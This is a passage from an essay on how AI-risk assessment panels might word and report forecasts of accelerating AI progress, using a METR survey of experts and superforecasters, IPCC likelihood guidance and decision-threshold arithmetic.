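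No single benchmark can compare models that far apart, so METR based the definition on what a hypothetical panel of experts would conclude about the models' economic value. Applying the definition would require someone to convene that panel. Despite careful drafting, some forecasters seem to have interpreted the question differently from others.

A measure can be too simple to inform policy. More than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, in a question that defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the 96% but think the definition is so watered down that the answer means little for policy.

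The deadline can also become outdated. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by 1 January 2027, less than three months from now. If progress kept its old pace until July 2027, it would then have to run at about 3.7 times that pace for 18 months to count. The next assessment therefore needs a later deadline and a new survey, because the 8% and 20% don't apply to a period ending in 2030 or 2031.

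### Decide whether the evidence supports a probability

The IPCC's criteria A to F set how precise authors may be. AI acceleration looks like case A, in which authors understand the processes behind a quantity poorly and should report only the evidence and agreement. The survey moves it towards case E, because Mastrandrea and colleagues accept expert judgement as a basis for a probability. But case E requires high confidence, and the survey had 18 respondents, eight of them experts. Of the eight, one had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a relevant area, and three more had done machine learning research. METR calls the results suggestive and some of the averages fragile, since participants' answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

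An IPCC team would therefore have no good grounds for giving "unlikely" as its own judgement of an acceleration. It could still report that two groups in the survey gave medians of 8% and 20%, because doing so doesn't require much confidence in either forecast.

The drawback is that people may drop the attribution when they repeat the number, as journalists did with the September paper on an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor would also object, because they think policymakers should ignore aggregate numbers that come from "simply surveying a bunch of researchers" and forecasters should explain their process and evidence. So the number should appear with a description of who gave it, how many people that was, and when.

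A larger, more formal survey would be better, but it would be harder to run. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop with 22 specialists, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn that collecting expert judgements takes time and an experienced facilitator, and that experts struggle to give informed estimates when they have no data to start from. Experts judging AI acceleration are close to that position.

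### Put the number first

Printing a numerical range beside the probability word has the best experimental support of these steps. The range should be as narrow as the evidence allows, so here it would be 8–20% instead of the IPCC's 0–33%.

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar proposal for judging whether AI systems treat people fairly. Under this proposal, an evaluator could put the chance that a model produces inaccurate information between 25% and 50%, instead of at 40%. The lower figure is the chance of two heads in two coin flips, and the upper one is the chance of heads in a single flip.

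*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) contains the closest thing to an IPCC likelihood scale for AI risk. Each level is ten times as probable as the one below it. The top level runs from 10% to 100% and the next from 1% to 10%, so the two forecasts fall on different levels, which would help the government in the example. But 20% and 95% fall on the same level, so the scale suits rare disasters better than events of moderate probability.

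Wisakanto and colleagues also illustrate each level with everyday events, which is a good idea, but the examples need careful checking. They use seven heads in a row for the level between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, but the chance is 1 in 128. They place three double sixes in a row, which has a chance of 1 in 46,656, two levels too high.

Authors can also add a phrase, such as "a small probability", which directs attention to the event, or "unlikely", which directs it away. Officials who think talk of acceleration is mostly hype will object that the positive phrase is slanted, with some reason, because positive phrases made people readier to act in the landslide experiment. Authors can reduce the slant by leaving the phrase out, since a bare range of 10–33% drew about as much attention to the event as "a small probability" did. They can also state both sides, as Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest,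 for example the chance of dying and the chance of surviving. Here that would be an 8–20% chance that the speed-up happens and an 80–92% chance that it doesn't.

IPCC authors often describe only the likely outcomes. Juanchich and colleagues found "likely" 26 times as often as "unlikely" in the Sixth Assessment Report. In their fourth experiment, 497 people in the UK thought more scientists would agree with the "likely" version of a forecast. But an assessment that described only the likely path of AI progress would leave out the less likely outcome that governments might need to prepare for.

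### Show who disagrees and how good the evidence is

The range "8–20%" runs from one group's median to another's, and some individuals' estimates were probably outside it. A reader could mistake it for a margin of error around a shared estimate of 14%, so the assessment should name the groups and give each one's figure. The Forecasting Research Institute does this for its question about eight-hour software tasks, where the median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

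With separate figures for the experts and the superforecasters, a minister can see that the decision depends on which group she believes. In the $5 billion example, the preparations are worth their cost if she gives the experts at least a sixth of the weight and the superforecasters the rest.

The evidence is mixed on whether to give more weight to subject experts or forecasting specialists. Narayanan and Kapoor trust forecasting specialists more, because research has found that subject experts forecast worse than people trained in forecasting. But in the 2022 tournament, the experts did better on all four AI questions with known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the two groups usually forecast similar progress, and when they differ, the experts tend to expect more.

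People who think consensus gives a panel its authority will object to this step. But even Rishi Bommasani, a strong supporter of consensus, accepts that panels should record dissent. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, he suggests that the conference hold debates on disputed questions and survey researchers before and after. Such a survey could reach far more than 18 people and show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind.

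Calibrated terms aren't suited to showing disagreement, though Bommasani describes them as the IPCC's way of reflecting it when authors can't reach consensus. A united panel and a divided one could both call an event "unlikely", which is why Mastrandrea and colleagues rate agreement separately from likelihood.

The assessment should therefore add "limited evidence, low agreement" in a separate sentence, so that readers don't try to merge the rating with the probability. *Applications of Risk Science* likewise asks evaluators to describe the knowledge behind an estimate and how strong that knowledge is. Readers may discount a number with a poor rating, each by a different amount. Authors should expect this, but hiding the rating to avoid it would be misleading.

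### Separate the conditions from the consequences

Bengio and colleagues reported 18% for a world in which AI systems outperform researchers on month-long projects, without saying whose estimate it was. According to METR, it was the superforecasters' median. The experts' median under the same condition was 20.5%, almost the same as their original 20%.

So the two groups mostly disagree about whether such systems will arrive. They hardly differ on how probable a threefold speed-up would be if the systems did arrive. METR concludes that seeing whether AI matches people on such projects would settle most of the dispute. A government can therefore watch for the systems and prepare when they appear.

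The experts' figures fit together awkwardly, though. If they saw a 3% chance of acceleration without these systems, either they were about 97% sure that the systems would arrive or they thought the systems made little difference. With eight people, the medians might also be inconsistent by chance.

A panel could instead estimate the probability of each condition and multiply them, but this is risky when the conditions are related. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk assume independence, and that this is rarely justified. They add that checking the assumption quickly gets harder as quantities are added, since five quantities form 10 pairs and ten form 45. Suppose an acceleration needs three things, each with a 40% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 6.4%. If they always occur together, it is 40%. The $5 billion preparations are well worth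 the money at 40% but not at 6.4%.

The survey also asked about consequences, on which the two groups disagreed much more. For each of four extreme events, including world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. The groups' estimates differ by a factor of more than 36 on these events, compared with 2.5 on acceleration. Both groups gave higher probabilities when they assumed a threefold acceleration, but a gap remained.

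If an acceleration does the $50 billion of damage in only one case out of four, the preparations are worth their cost only when the chance of acceleration is above 40%, and both groups' forecasts are far below that. An assessment that gives only the probability of acceleration leaves out how likely an acceleration is to do the damage, which is what the forecasters disagree about most.

Reporting these extremes takes extra sentences, and a newspaper may print the 18% without the 0.5%, so some contributors will want to leave both out.

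### Date the judgement and score it later

METR published the survey in August 2025, so its figures were about six months old when the AI report appeared and are now more than a year old. Including the date adds three or four words to the sentence.

Scoring forecasts takes more work, because somebody has to record them and judge whether they came true. It also shows when the authors were wrong, and Kent thought that writers often chose vague phrases to avoid this.

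One outcome will not reveal much about whether 8% or 20% was the better forecast. If no threefold speed-up happens, the evidence favours 8% by a factor of only 1.15, and if one does happen, it favours 20% by a factor of 2.5. A panel should therefore publish some forecasts that it can check sooner, such as whether AI will outperform researchers on month-long projects by a given date.

Forecasters have already made testable predictions about AI in biology. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The respondents predicted the results of a trial of whether chatbots help novices with laboratory work, and the researchers then compared the predictions with the results.

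### Three illustrative versions

The drafts below are illustrations, written as if for the February 2026 report. No panel has adopted them.

> *Illustration 1, for an executive summary.* By 2030, AI progress could slow, continue at its current pace or speed up. In an August 2025 survey of 18 forecasters, the median probability of a threefold speed-up before 2029 was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among generalist forecasters with strong records. The evidence is limited and agreement is low.

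> *Illustration 2.* Forecasters see an 8–20% chance that, before 2029, AI will advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. In an August 2025 survey, the median forecast was 20% among eight AI forecasting experts and 8% among ten superforecasters. If AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects, the medians rise to 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. The groups disagree far more about the consequences. For each of four extreme disruptions to society, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The evidence is limited and agreement is low. We will compare these forecasts with events in 2029.

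> *Illustration 3 is for a panel that will not endorse a probability.* We cannot estimate the chance of a threefold speed-up in AI progress before 2029 (limited evidence, low agreement). Some published forecasts put it below 10% and others above. Some precautions are worth taking only if the chance is above 10%.

The first version is longer than the original sentence, but a minister could use it. The third leaves out the panel's own estimate but, unlike "plausible", makes clear to her that the chance might be large enough to matter.

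All three give figures for an acceleration but none for a slowdown, so a reader may think about the acceleration and forget the slowdown. The remaining 80–92% covers a plateau, steady growth, and even a twofold speed-up, which many people would call dramatic. The next survey should ask the same people to divide 100% among slower, similar and faster progress on one measure.

### Which steps are untested for AI

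Most of this procedure comes from research on other subjects. There seems to be no experiment in which people read differently worded judgements about AI acceleration.

| Step | Where the support comes from | Status for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Define the event | Forecasting practice | In use, with some confusion among respondents |
| Check whether evidence supports a probability | IPCC guidance | Untested |
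| Print a number or narrow range | Experiments on climate and intelligence wording | Proposed for AI evaluation; reader effects untested |
| Choose a phrase that points to the event | Experiments, mostly on climate forecasts | Untested |
| Report groups separately | Forecasting surveys | In use; reader effects untested |
| Rate the evidence separately | IPCC guidance and risk science | Proposed for AI evaluation; untested for acceleration |
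| State conditions and extremes | IPCC guidance | Asked about in the pilot study; reader effects untested |
| Date and score | Forecasting tournaments | In use for forecasts of test scores and trials |

A panel could test the three drafts cheaply by showing each to a few hundred people, including some officials, and asking what probability they thought it meant and whether they would pay for the preparations.

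### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed case against numerical forecasts, focusing on the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

A forecaster can't estimate the risk that AI will cause human extinction by counting similar cases, as a car insurer does, because there are none. She also can't calculate it from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, because thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size, but there is no comparable theory of technological progress and government. She therefore has to rely on personal judgement, and judgements vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it very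 close to zero.

A good track record can't show who is right about such small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. Showing which is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

This argument is strong for extinction but weaker for a threefold speed-up. Fifty similar, independent events would usually be enough to settle the dispute between 8% and 20%, because about four would happen if 8% were right and about ten if 20% were. But fifty similar events are hard to find. Nobody has a record of forecasting AI accelerations, and skill at predicting test scores may not carry over.

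Narayanan and Kapoor call forecasts of AI milestones "more achievable and meaningful" than forecasts of extinction. A forecast of a threefold speed-up falls somewhere between the two. They also demand less justification for policies with lower stakes, and their argument about legitimacy helps to decide which policies such a forecast could support. A government has to explain itself to the people whose freedom it limits. It would struggle to defend a ban on openly released models with the guesses of 18 forecasters, but could more easily defend spending on preparations.

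Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that numbers improve communication. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that experts turn vague fears into numbers and policymakers turn the numbers back into vague fears. The Khan example does show that a number needs context, and an assessment can supply some of it by stating what kind of precaution would be justified at that probability.

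A decision implies a judgement about probability even when nobody states a number. A minister who declines the $5 billion preparations acts as if the chance of acceleration were below 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that fit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. A commenter on their essay asked whether such policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. To check whether they would, someone has to state how high the risk might be.

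### Would scenarios be better?

Bengio and colleagues call planning across several scenarios essential, and Mastrandrea and colleagues see value in information that supports decisions suited to many possible futures. Policymakers can choose a policy that works in all four OECD scenarios without estimating how likely each one is. A reporting rule for AI companies might be such a policy.

But deciding on a precaution that is worthwhile in only one scenario does require a probability for that scenario. Jackson and colleagues argue that scenarios can't support defensible thresholds or trade-offs between policies without numbers, and that numbers alone don't give a coherent picture of a risk. One of their co-authors, Malcolm Murray, was a chapter lead on the AI report.

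Their own methods aren't yet suited to this question. They focus on cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear attacks, and on some cases of losing control of AI. One of the two approaches they compare uses Bayesian networks, diagrams that link causes to effects with probabilities. A standard network can't contain a loop, but the acceleration that worries forecasters is a feedback loop, so modellers would have to extend the method before using it here.

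Planners who prefer scenarios can still calculate the threshold probability above which a precaution is worthwhile, without estimating the actual probability. They can then ask whether the evidence puts the chance clearly above or below that threshold. Both groups' forecasts justify a precaution with a threshold of 1%, and neither group's justify one with a threshold of 50%. A better estimate is worth seeking only when the threshold falls among the forecasts, as 10% does.

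### Will governments sign numbers?

Governments accept numerical probabilities, at least when a scale fixes the numbers in advance. The IPCC's member governments urged authors to implement the 2010 guidance note, including its likelihood ranges, and American and British intelligence agencies also attach ranges to their probability words. Governments may still resist a figure that obliges them to spend money or explain why they didn't.

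The objection hardly applies to the AI report, because no government approves its text. It would apply more if AI assessments became more like the IPCC's. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) summarises advice from Pouget and Dennis, who recommend involving policymakers as the IPCC does, covering benefits as well as risks, and producing several complementary reports with different contributors. They want more countries to take part, but this could lead to weaker wording.

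A panel could limit how much governments soften its judgements by letting them comment on the whole report but not edit any passage that reports survey results. It is harder for a delegation to dispute that the median of eight people's estimates was 20% than to dispute that an acceleration is "unlikely". Having several reports would also help, because a government that softened one would leave the others unchanged, although readers would need to know which reports drew on the same survey.

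### Does correcting for understatement add a new bias?

Forecasts of AI test scores have often been too low, so a panel might want to raise the 8%. If it doubles the figure to 16% without explaining why, a minister who has read about the same low forecasts may double it again, to 32%, and spend money on precautions that the original forecast would not have justified.

It also isn't clear that forecasts of acceleration are too low. Errors in forecasting test scores don't show how people err in forecasting the speed of research. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to expect estimates of AI risk to be too high. One is that people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. Something similar could affect a survey that recruits people for their experience in forecasting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that under one popular scoring rule, the penalty for giving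 0% to something that happens is unlimited, which encourages forecasters to guess high when they are unsure.

Under this procedure, a panel publishes the figures it already has, along with the groups' names and past errors. It does not have to raise any of the figures. If the panel's members think the survey figures are too low, they can add their own median and give their reasons, for example "The forecasters we surveyed gave 8% and 20%. Our own median is 25%, because AI systems have taken on more research work since then." A reader can then accept the correction, reject it or check it later.
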